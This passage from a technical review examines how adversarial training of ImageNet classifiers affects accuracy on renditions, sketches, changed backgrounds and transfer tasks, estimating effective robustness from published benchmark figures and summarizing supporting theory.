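| ResNet-152 | 78.2% → 72.4% | 40.5% → 47.2% | 27.9% → 29.9% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 76.8% | 46.6% → 53.5% | 32.4% → 39.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 53.5% → 59.4% | 40.1% → 45.1% |

All four models lose 6 to 10 points of clean accuracy and gain 5 to 7 points on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, so the sampling error on a score near 40% is only about 0.3 points, and chance in the choice of images cannot explain the gains. Results vary more on ImageNet-Sketch, where the ResNet-50 loses a little and Swin-B gains as much as it does on ImageNet-R.

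The other seven pairs look similar. Ten of the eleven robust networks outperform their standard versions on ImageNet-R, and eight do so on ImageNet-Sketch. The gains are largest for the two ViTs, whose standard versions are weak for their size. The exception on ImageNet-R is a Wide-ResNet-50. Its standard version has a clean accuracy of 81.5%, higher than that of the deeper ResNet-152, and adversarial training lowers accuracy by 11 points on ordinary photographs, 2 on renditions and 9 on sketches.

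Robust networks from other groups give smaller gains. Liu and colleagues included two other robust ResNet-50s, which beat the standard ResNet-50 by 2.9 and 4.0 points on ImageNet-R but trail it by about 2 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Three robust XCiT transformers gain between 0.7 and 2.8 points on renditions and nothing on sketches. Adversarial training therefore improves ImageNet-R accuracy fairly consistently across training recipes, though the size of the gain varies.

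The benchmark also includes a ResNet-152 from the feature-denoising project, trained with a much larger perturbation budget of 16/255. It reaches 43.5% on ImageNet-R and 23.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. The plain robust ResNet-152 in the table does better on both, so a network doesn't need denoising layers to gain on renditions.

### ρ and τ for the robust ResNet-50

The robust ResNet-50 gains on one of these sets, loses on the other, and loses heavily on ImageNetV2. Comparing ρ across all three sets makes the pattern clearer. Liu and colleagues do not calculate ρ, but their accuracies are enough to estimate it. A simple baseline β for the estimate is the straight line in logit space through two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L.

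Start with clean accuracy. For the standard ResNet-50, logit(0.759) = 1.147, and for ConvNeXt-L, logit(0.843) = 1.681. Their accuracies on ImageNet-R give logit(0.354) = −0.602 and logit(0.535) = 0.140. The slope and intercept of the line are then

$$w=\frac{0.140-(-0.602)}{1.681-1.147}=1.39,\qquad b=-0.602-1.39\times 1.147=-2.196$$

The robust ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 66.1%, and logit(0.661) = 0.668. Put into the line, this gives

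$$\beta(66.1\%)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}(1.39\times 0.668-2.196)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}(-1.27)\approx 22\%$$

A standard network with this clean accuracy should therefore label about 22% of the renditions correctly. The robust network labels 40.3% correctly, so ρ = 40.3 − 22.0 = +18.3 points. The standard ResNet-50 gets 35.4%, so τ = 40.3 − 35.4 = +4.9 points. The same steps give the table's values for the other two sets.

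| Test set | Slope of the line | Standard ResNet-50 | Prediction at 66.1% clean accuracy | Robust ResNet-50 | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.96 | 63.3% | 52.1% | 53.0% | +0.9 | −10.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.39 | 35.4% | 22.0% | 40.3% | +18.3 | +4.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.51 | 23.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% | +9.2 | −1.2 |

The robust network lies almost on the fitted line for ImageNetV2, far above it for ImageNet-R and moderately above it for ImageNet-Sketch. On these lines, ten points less clean accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 11 points on ImageNetV2, 13 on ImageNet-R and 10 on ImageNet-Sketch. The network's ρ of 18.3 points on renditions more than offsets the loss there. Its ρ of 9.2 points on sketches is not quite enough, so its τ is slightly negative, meaning it does slightly worse than the network without adversarial training, even though its sketch accuracy is well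 above what its clean accuracy predicts.

This is partly because the lines for renditions and sketches are steeper than the one for ImageNetV2. The baseline falls quickly as clean accuracy drops, so a network can have a large ρ just by keeping its accuracy on renditions or sketches steady.

Applying the same three lines to the other robust networks gives the following estimates of ρ, in points.

| Robust model | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
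|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.9 | +18.3 | +9.2 |
| ResNet-152 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +11.4 |
| Swin-B | +0.1 | +16.5 | +14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | +0.2 | +20.0 | +18.6 |

On ImageNetV2, all four reproduce the near-zero result of Taori and colleagues, with networks and training runs that were not in the 2020 testbed. The gain on ImageNet-R is about the same for every architecture, while the gain on ImageNet-Sketch is twice as large for ConvNeXt-L as for the ResNet-50. The Wide-ResNet-50 is the only network with a negative τ on renditions, but even its ρ there is about +15 points. It is less accurate on renditions than its twin because its clean accuracy fell so far.

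### How far to trust a line through two networks

A line through two points fits both exactly, so the fit can't be used to estimate the baseline's error. Any peculiarity of the standard ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-L directly affects the baseline. The robust ResNet-50's clean accuracy is also ten points below the lower of the two, so the baseline's prediction for it is an extrapolation.

The extrapolation works well for VGG13, an old convolutional network in the same benchmark that was not used to draw the lines. Its clean accuracy is 69.6%, close to that of the robust ResNet-50. The lines predict that it will score 56.0% on ImageNetV2, 26.0% on ImageNet-R and 15.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, and its actual scores are 57.3%, 25.5% and 15.4%.

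Other standard networks lie further from the line. On both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, Swin-B is about 5 points below it and DenseNet-121 is about 3 points above it, so a single ρ of 3 or 4 points on these sets means little. The results also depend on the second network used to draw the line. With Swin-B in place of ConvNeXt-L, the line through ResNet-50 is flatter, and the robust ResNet-50's ρ drops from 18.3 to 14.9 on ImageNet-R and from 9.2 to 6.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is then exactly zero. The gain on renditions is far larger than this uncertainty. The gain on sketches is fairly certain to be positive, but its size could be off by a third.

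A separate problem affects only ImageNet-R. Its baseline should use clean accuracy on its own 200 classes, but Liu and colleagues report clean accuracy only for all 1,000. Using the 1,000-class figure would stretch the horizontal axis and barely change ρ if the clean accuracies of standard and robust networks were related in the same way on both sets of classes, but they may not be. ImageNet-R leaves out many pairs of near-identical dog breeds. If adversarial training mainly reduces accuracy on such fine distinctions, robust networks would have higher clean accuracy on the 200 classes than the overall figure suggests, which would raise the baseline and lower ρ.

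The denoising ResNet-152 suggests that this error is small. Its clean accuracy is 65.4%, and the two-point line gives it a ρ of 22.3 points on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues, who used the correct 200 classes and fitted their line to 78 standard models, got 22.7 for the best network of the same project. The two may not be the same network, so the agreement is encouraging but not proof. The error does not affect ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes, or τ.

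### The effect of the perturbation budget

All the robust networks that Liu and colleagues trained have a budget of 4/255, which is a common choice for resisting attacks but has not been shown to be best for cartoons. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s, including a series of robust models that differ only in the attack used during training. One model in the series has a budget of zero, so it was trained with the same recipe but without adversarially altered images. This makes it a cleaner control than a ready-made standard network. They also ran every model on the same machines with identical image processing, because small differences in resizing or decompressing images can shift scores.

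The accuracies in this table are theirs. The values of ρ come from the two-point lines above, so they combine two studies and are approximate.

| L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ρ on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 75.8% | 35.8% | +0.5 | 23.5% | +0.6 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.7% | 39.4% | +7.5 | 24.7% | +4.6 |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 41.0% | +11.7 | 24.5% | +6.4 |
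| 2/255 | 69.1% | 39.3% | +13.9 | 23.1% | +8.0 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 38.9% | +19.2 | 21.9% | +10.8 |
| 8/255 | 54.5% | 34.8% | +22.3 | 18.6% | +12.1 |

The control lies almost on both lines, so the baseline from one study seems to suit the networks of the other. On both sets, ρ rises with every increase in the budget, but accuracy does not. On ImageNet-R, accuracy peaks at 1/255, about 5 points above the control, and by 8/255 it is a point below the control. On ImageNet-Sketch, it peaks at 0.5/255, only about 1 point above the control, and from 2/255 upwards the robust networks are less accurate than the control.

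The network with a budget of 8/255 is therefore the most robust to renditions by ρ, but by τ it is the only one in the series that offers no benefit on them. The last row also relies most heavily on extrapolation, since no standard network in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues has a clean accuracy below 69.6%. Measured accuracy is the better guide for someone choosing a network, and it favours a budget much smaller than the usual one.

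In this series, the gain at 4/255 is about 3 points on ImageNet-R, somewhat less than the 4.9 points in ARES-Bench. Differences between the recipes of the robust and the standard ResNet-50 may explain the gap. The 3-point gain is between networks trained with the same recipe and different attacks, so it is good evidence that the attack itself raises accuracy on renditions, at least for this architecture.

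### Why averages hide the gain

Liu and colleagues noticed that their robust models did better on test sets with unusual image styles, such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Their main finding, however, is that adversarial training improves resistance to attack and degrades natural robustness. Both statements fit their data, but the second depends heavily on averaging across test sets.

ARES-Bench ranks models by their mean score on the ten test sets. For the ResNet-50, adversarial training lowers this mean from 34.1% to 30.2%, a total loss of 38.8 points across the ten sets. The three sets of ordinary photographs, where every robust model's score falls about as much as its clean accuracy, contribute 29.0 points of loss. ObjectNet, unusual viewpoints and image corruptions contribute another 21.8, and ImageNet-Sketch 1.2. Scores rise by a combined 13.2 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and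 a set of photographs repainted in the style of artworks. Most of the drop in the mean therefore reflects the drop in clean accuracy, which affects the scores on all three sets of ordinary photographs.

Adversarial training improves both Swin-B and ConvNeXt-L by at least 5 points on renditions and on sketches, even though Swin-B's mean falls from 46.7% to 42.0% and ConvNeXt-L's from 51.0% to 44.4%. Someone who saw only the ranking would wrongly conclude that adversarial training had made both networks worse on every benchmark.

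The overall score for shifted images in the benchmark by Li and colleagues can similarly obscure gains on renditions, because ImageNet-R makes up only an eighth of it. A 6-point gain on renditions would raise the overall score by less than one point. Taori and colleagues did not average over natural shifts, but none of the shifts in their main text consists of drawings or other artworks.

An average makes sense for someone who expects to meet all the test sets equally often. Few users are in that position. A company that sorts scanned illustrations cares about ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and for it a robust ConvNeXt-L is a better choice than the standard one. (A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection is better still on both sets.)

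### Robust models from 2025

More recent studies have tested newer kinds of adversarial training on both sets. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit with many robustness methods, reports scores on renditions and sketches for two variants of adversarial training, but only clean and attacked scores for its plain adversarially trained networks. A ResNet-50 trained with the first variant, AdvProp, gets 40.1% on ImageNet-R and 26.0% on ImageNet-Sketch in the version its inventors released, and 37.4% and 24.7% in the toolkit's own version. The standard ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested get about 36% and 24%. The second variant, discrete adversarial training, attacks an image through a vocabulary of visual tokens instead of through its pixels. A ViT-B/16 trained this way gets 49.6% on renditions and 36.5% on sketches.

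These networks lose no clean accuracy: the ResNet-50 reaches about 77% and the ViT about 81%. Their ρ by the two-point lines is at most 4 points, which is within the scatter of standard networks. They therefore gain little, if anything, beyond what their clean accuracy predicts. Plain adversarial training has a much larger ρ, but most of it only makes up for lost clean accuracy.

The largest robust models of 2025 build on CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP can label a picture without any training on ImageNet by finding the class name, written as a short text, that best matches it. It is already very good at renditions. OpenAI's version gets 87.8% on ImageNet-R and 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch.

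Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared two ways of making such a network robust. The one that takes less compute fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP on adversarially perturbed ImageNet photographs. TeCoA does this with class labels, while FARE uses no labels and is designed to preserve the original network's features. The number after each name is the attack budget in units of 1/255.

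| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, size L) | 75.5% | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| TeCoA, budget 2 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
| FARE, budget 2 | 74.5% | 85.5% | 59.7% |
| TeCoA, budget 4 | 74.9% | 74.4% | 54.2% |
| FARE, budget 4 | 70.8% | 80.2% | 56.7% |
| ΔCLIP (size H) | 74.8% | 91.3% | 68.3% |

All four fine-tuned networks lose accuracy on ImageNet-R, by up to 13 points, and only one keeps its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Networks trained on ImageNet alone show the opposite result. TeCoA with a budget of 2/255 gains almost 5 points on ordinary photographs but loses 8 on renditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, whose images are much less varied than CLIP's training images. If so, the loss may have little to do with the attacks, since fine-tuning on clean ImageNet photographs could also make CLIP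 worse at recognizing drawings. The comparison doesn't include a network fine-tuned that way.

The researchers trained ΔCLIP's image network on attacked images from the start, which takes a lot of compute, using about 5.8 billion samples from a web collection. It beats CLIP on both sets, with 91.3% on renditions and 68.3% on sketches, at nearly the same clean accuracy. When an attacker alters the renditions with a budget of 4/255, ΔCLIP still labels 81.5% of a sample correctly, whereas the standard CLIP gets none right.

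These are the highest scores of any robust model discussed here, but they are little help in judging how much adversarial training contributed. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the CLIP in the table, takes larger input images, and was trained on a different dataset with partly machine-written captions. Wang and colleagues report no standard network of the same size trained on the same data, so ΔCLIP has no τ value.

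## The case that adversarial training makes other natural shifts worse

A cartoon of a dog changes the dog's colours and texture and often drops the background. Other natural shifts keep the object the same but change the background or camera angle. Robust models lose accuracy on these shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that lower clean accuracy is only part of the reason, and that adversarial training also makes a network rely more on cues that merely accompany the object.

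They divide the features a network can use into core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which only correlate with the label in the training images. For a duck, the shape of the bird is core and the lake behind it is spurious. A network that relies on the lake does well on photographs of ducks on lakes but does worse when the duck is on a lawn.

### A linear model with one useful and one misleading feature

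The theory covers linear regression, not image classification. The target is Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where the features X are Gaussian with covariance Σ and W is independent noise with standard deviation σ_w. The true weights θ* are zero on every spurious feature. An attacker may add to X any δ with Lp norm up to ε, and training minimises the expected squared error after the attack.

The attacker's best move has a simple form. Adding δ shifts the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, and the largest shift within the budget is ε‖θ‖_q, where q is the dual of p (1/p + 1/q = 1). The attacker always pushes in the direction that makes the existing error bigger, so the worst squared error is (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)². The error before the attack is Gaussian with some standard deviation σ_θ, and the average size of such a variable is c₁σ_θ with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Multiplying out gives the loss

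$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2c_1\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2,\qquad \sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^T\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$$

Adversarial training therefore trades off ordinary error against the size of the weights. That size is the largest absolute weight for an L1 attack, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an L2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity attack.

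Two features are enough to see the consequences. Let the core feature have variance 1 and true weight 1. Let the spurious feature have standard deviation s, true weight 0 and correlation r with the core feature, with r between 0 and 1. If the model gives them weights a and b,

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(1-a)^2-2rs(1-a)\,b+s^2b^2+\sigma_w^2$$

Without an attacker, the best choice is a = 1 and b = 0, so standard training puts no weight on the spurious feature. With an attacker, larger weights increase the loss, so training lowers a below 1. A positive b then reduces the loss through the middle term, because the spurious feature can replace some of the core signal that the model no longer uses.

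What this substitution costs depends on the norm. For an L2 attack, the length √(a² + b²) hardly changes when b rises slightly from zero, so a little weight on the spurious feature costs almost nothing and lowers the error. Training always takes the bargain. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives, for s = 1,

$$\frac{b}{a}=\frac{r\lambda}{1+\lambda-r^2}$$

where λ is a positive number that grows with ε. (This is the solution of ridge regression, which penalises squared weights.) With r = 0.5, the spurious weight is 6% of the core weight at λ = 0.1 and 29% at λ = 1, and it approaches 50% as λ grows. An L1 attack has an even stronger effect, because b is completely free until it reaches a. With a large enough budget, the two weights become equal.

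For an L-infinity attack, the size is a + b, so a unit of weight costs the same on either feature. Call that cost P. At the best value of a, one more unit on the core feature would bring a benefit of exactly P, and a first unit on the spurious feature brings rs times as much. The slope of the loss at b = 0 is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=(1-rs)\,P$$

The model uses the spurious feature only if rs > 1. This never happens when both features have the same scale, since r is below 1. With r = 0.5, the model uses the spurious feature only if its spread is more than twice that of the core feature. Scale matters because the attacker's budget ε is an absolute amount, so it disturbs a feature less, relative to its size, when the feature's scale is larger.

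Moayeri and colleagues computed a larger case numerically, with two core and three spurious features. As the budget grew, L1 and L2 training shifted more of the squared weight to the spurious features, while L-infinity training did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. They then broke the correlation by adding noise to the link between the spurious and core features. This hurt models that could use all five features more than models restricted to the core features, regardless of which had the lower loss beforehand.

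The argument is sound for the model it describes, but that model differs from real image classification in important ways. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which suits backgrounds better than colour or texture. The argument also describes the ideal solution with unlimited data. Standard training in the model does not rely on spurious features, whereas real networks trained the standard way do use backgrounds.

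### Measuring reliance on the background

The experiments use 20 robust ImageNet networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five L2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five L-infinity budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255), plus a standard version of each architecture. The L-infinity ResNet-50s have the same clean accuracies as the ones Gavrikov and Keuper tested on renditions, so they are almost certainly the same networks.

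Two of the benchmarks paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One version puts each object on a background from another image of the same class, and another uses a background from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, while the test images are split evenly between matching and mismatched backgrounds. The researchers froze each network's features, trained only a new linear classifier, and measured how much worse it did on the mismatched images.

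The other two benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, leave the background in place and add noise to parts of the image. If noise on the object hurts accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network relies mainly on the object. RIVAL10 has ten coarse classes with outlined objects, and Salient ImageNet-1M marks the core regions of images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both scores adjust for the network's general robustness to noise.

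| Benchmark | Robust networks with an L2 budget | Robust networks with an L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 have a larger background gap than the standard network | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 lose more on mismatched backgrounds | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Reliance on the object falls as the budget rises | Also falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Reliance on core regions falls as the budget rises | Does not fall |

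All the evidence on L2 adversarial training suggests that it makes classifiers more sensitive to background changes, and the effect grows almost steadily with the budget. At a budget of 5, a ResNet-50 loses 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the backgrounds become random, against 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. A Wide-ResNet-50 trained with the same budget has a background gap 50% larger than the standard version. Five more architectures trained with an L2 budget of 3 showed the same tendency.

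Five out of ten is the expected result if L-infinity training has no consistent effect on the background gap, and six out of ten is hardly different. This matters for the comparison with renditions, because most of the robust models that do well on renditions were trained with an L-infinity budget.

These tests don't fully control for clean accuracy. An L2 budget of 5 lowers the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%, and the study has no standard network with similarly low accuracy to compare it with. A weak standard classifier might also rely on backgrounds. Comparing the two norms is a better control. The ResNet-50 has 62.8% clean accuracy with an L2 budget of 3 and 63.9% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the other budgets also pair up at similar accuracies. The L2 networks still rely more on backgrounds, so clean accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

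Moayeri and colleagues explain the split on Salient ImageNet-1M by feature scale. They suggest that with 1,000 finely divided classes, an attacker needs only a small change to make a background indicate the wrong class, so backgrounds count as small-scale features and L-infinity training gains nothing from them. With ten very different classes, the backgrounds are further apart. This explanation fits the theory, but they offered it after seeing the result and did not measure the scale of any feature in real images.

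### When L-infinity training reduces the reliance

Some of the Wide-ResNet-50s adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget have a smaller background gap than the standard network. The linear regression cannot produce this result, because its standard model doesn't rely on the spurious feature and so adversarial training has no reliance to reduce. The researchers leave the result as an open problem.

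In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) reply with a model of classification in which standard training does use the spurious feature. The model has two features, each with two Gaussian clusters, one for each value of the feature. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. A feature's separability is m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ is the centre of a cluster and Σ its covariance. It measures how far apart the clusters lie relative to their spread.

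Full adversarial training is hard to analyse, so they replace it with two steps. First, they fit a linear classifier to clean data. Then they use it to perturb the data once and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare both classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

L2 perturbations gave no reliable improvement. L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced data when the spurious correlation was moderate, and also under a strong correlation if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both norms reduced accuracy, as in the 2022 paper. Part of the reason is that an L-infinity attack moves every feature by the same amount, which removes a larger share of the weaker signal. If the background is the weaker signal,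 training makes the classifier rely more on the object.

Wang and colleagues checked these predictions with ordinary adversarial training, perturbing the data at every step, and found the same pattern. But they used a linear classifier and artificial two-dimensional data, and their theoretical calculations used a small perturbation budget. They also acknowledge that there is no good way to measure separability in real images. Their result makes the mixed L-infinity findings less surprising, but it does not predict which ImageNet networks will show them.

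### ObjectNet and unusual viewpoints

ObjectNet changes backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints in real photographs, so it tests the claim more directly than pasted backgrounds do. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet and found a lower ratio for robust models than for standard ones. On images with synthetic corruptions, which degrade both the object and the background, the ratio stayed roughly constant. They conclude that robust models are worse on ObjectNet even after allowing for their lower clean accuracy.

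The ratio is not a good way to make that allowance, because it drops with clean accuracy even among networks without adversarial training. In the ARES-Bench results of Liu and colleagues, the ratios for standard networks are 0.32 for ConvNeXt-L, 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.15 for VGG13. Using ρ and τ gives a fairer comparison, and ARES-Bench has the data for both.

Its ImageNet-V column covers 10,000 pictures of 3D objects from viewpoints that an attack algorithm chose because they mislead classifiers. The robust networks were all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

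| Architecture | Clean accuracy, standard → robust | ObjectNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 17.9% → 9.1% | 12.5% → 7.5% | 0.1% → 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% → 72.4% | 20.0% → 13.0% | 14.8% → 9.4% | 6.4% → 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 76.8% | 25.5% → 15.5% | 20.2% → 11.8% | 35.8% → 13.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 22.0% → 12.8% | 41.3% → 14.1% |

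All eleven robust networks with a standard counterpart are less accurate than that counterpart on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-V. Most lose a third or more of the standard network's ObjectNet accuracy. The two ViTs lose the least, 1.6 and 0.5 points, but their standard versions are weak to begin with.

Lower clean accuracy alone could explain this loss. The two-point line used for renditions, through the standard ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L, predicts 11.9% on ObjectNet for a network with 66.1% clean accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 gets 9.1%, so its ρ is about −3 points. But the same line predicts 13.7% for the standard VGG13, which gets 10.4%, and an error of that size could account for the robust network's whole shortfall.

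A line through all 13 standard convolutional networks in the benchmark is safer. In logit space it has a slope of 1.27 and an intercept of −3.08. It predicts 9.7% for the robust ResNet-50, which gives that model a ρ of only −0.6. The third column of the next table gives the drop in the line's prediction between the standard and the robust clean accuracy, and the fourth gives the rest of the loss.

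| Architecture | Change on ObjectNet (τ) | Part expected from lower clean accuracy | Remainder | ρ of the robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −8.8 | −6.8 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | −7.0 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Swin-B | −10.0 | −8.9 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | −9.4 | −9.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Lower clean accuracy explains at least three quarters of the loss in each case, and nearly all of it for ConvNeXt-L. The remaining loss is small but consistent in sign. All eleven robust networks lie 0.3 to 1.9 points below the line on ObjectNet, and they lie below a line fitted in the same way to ImageNet-V by the same range.

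These estimates are rough. Standard networks also scatter around the line, by up to about 1.4 points for the convolutional ones, and the standard ViT-L is 4.6 points below it. As with ImageNet-R, the clean accuracies cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of only the shared ones. Taori and colleagues' testbed avoids the mismatch in classes, and there resistance to attack has a weak negative correlation with ρ on ObjectNet (r = −0.26), in line with a small harm. (Most of those models had no adversarial training.)

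L-infinity training at the usual perturbation budget lowers accuracy on changed backgrounds and viewpoints by perhaps a point or two beyond the effect of lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet-R, the same robust networks score 16 to 20 points higher than their clean accuracy predicts (ρ). The extra harm may be larger for L2 networks, which relied more on backgrounds in the pasted-image tests, but ARES-Bench has no L2-trained versions of these architectures to compare.

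### Why ImageNet-A says little about robust models

The largest fall in ARES-Bench is on ImageNet-A, where the ConvNeXt-L's accuracy drops from 41.3% to 14.1%. Most of this drop comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that adversarial training harms recognition of difficult photographs.

The test set contains only photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong, so scores stay near zero up to a ResNet-50's clean accuracy and climb steeply above it. Adversarial training moves a network down this curve. A modern architecture that starts on the steep part therefore loses a lot of accuracy, while one that starts at the bottom has almost no accuracy to lose.

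Very low scores mean little, as the ResNet-50 results show. Adversarial training appears to raise the network's score from 0.1% to 2.6%, but Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, with no robustness method, and it got 2.17%. The apparent gain is therefore about what ordinary retraining would give. The standard network in ARES-Bench probably scores so low because the images were selected using that network or a very similar one.

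At higher accuracies, a robust network can even score higher on ImageNet-A than a standard one with about the same clean accuracy. The robust ConvNeXt-L, with 78.1% clean accuracy, gets 14.1%, while the standard ResNet-152, with 78.2%, gets 6.4%. This isn't a fair test of adversarial training either, because the architectures differ. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) warns that images selected with a ResNet-50, as ImageNet-A's were, may be harder for ResNets by design. The advantage disappears within the ViT family, where a standard ViT-S with 74.4% clean accuracy gets 8.8% and a robust ViT-B with 73.4% gets 8.9%.

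Taori and colleagues found no correlation between resistance to attack and ρ on ImageNet-A, even after allowing for the bend at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Results on ImageNet-A therefore support neither side of the dispute, and averages that include them, such as the one behind the overall ranking in ARES-Bench, make robust versions of modern architectures look worse than they are.

### Spurious features that help against an attacker

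If relying on the background is a way to resist attack, a network should be harder to attack when its training data contain a useful spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by tinting most images from five classes red and most from the other five green, and giving the rest the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18s in the standard way, varying how often the tint matched the class, up to 95% of the time, and attacked them on test images with the same pattern.

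Networks with a stronger tint correlation were more accurate on clean images, as expected. They were also more accurate under attack, where the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had the same effect.

The linear model may explain this. The tint raises one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64/255, whereas attack budgets in this field are usually 8/255 or less. An attacker can obscure the evidence for "cat" but cannot turn a red tint green. If the test images keep the tint, this spurious feature is the most reliable one the network has.

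Backgrounds have a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned their ImageNet networks separately on two versions of ImageNet-9, one with backgrounds that match the class and one with random backgrounds. They then attacked each fine-tuned network on the same kind of images it was fine-tuned on, using the norm and budget from its original training. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy in every case, and the gain was larger under attack in nearly every case.

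This contradicts a common account in which networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely on spurious correlations, so removing the correlations would remove the vulnerability. Moayeri and colleagues note that the two claims may concern different cues. The common account is mostly about patterns too faint for people to see, which a small perturbation can erase, while tints and backgrounds are large and visible. Removing visible spurious cues to prepare a classifier for new surroundings may therefore make it easier to attack in its original surroundings.

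## The case that robust features transfer better to new tasks

In 2020, two research groups found that robust ImageNet networks often make better starting points for new tasks than standard ones, although they are less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage is largest when a developer freezes the network's features and the new images are low-resolution.

### Two conflicting expectations

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) began with a reason to expect that they would transfer worse. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le had found that pretrained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better after transfer. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so by this rule it should make networks transfer worse.

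Other findings suggested that robust networks might transfer better. A network's features are the numbers fed into its last layer. Researchers can start from another image or from noise and adjust the pixels until the features match those of a chosen photograph. With a robust network the result looks roughly like the photograph, but with a standard network it usually doesn't. One hypothesis is that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes that people don't notice, so its features are closer to the ones people use. Such features might suit many tasks besides sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

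### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and versions of the ResNet-50 with two and four times the width. They trained a standard version of each architecture and robust versions with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, all with the same 90-epoch recipe. The clean accuracies match those of the ResNets that Moayeri and colleagues tested on changed backgrounds, so both studies almost certainly used the same networks, including the L2-trained ones that relied more on backgrounds in those tests.

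Seven of the twelve target datasets cover general objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256), indoor and outdoor scenes, food, and surface textures. The other five require fine distinctions between aircraft, cars, birds, flowers, or breeds of cat and dog. The training sets range from 2,040 images of flowers to 75,750 of food. Salman and colleagues tested both fixed-feature and full-network transfer. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, using the best architecture and training settings for each dataset and, for the robust networks, the best ε.

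| Target dataset | Fixed features: standard | Robust | Gain | Full network: standard | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | +21.08 | 86.20% | 89.22% | +3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | +14.21 | 97.72% | 98.70% | +0.98 |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | +6.81 | 91.37% | 91.37% | 0.00 |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | +5.72 | 86.19% | 86.26% | +0.07 |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | +3.59 | 88.61% | 89.10% | +0.49 |
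| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02% | 58.80% | +2.78 | 63.90% | 64.97% | +1.07 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | +2.53 | 94.85% | 95.67% | +0.82 |
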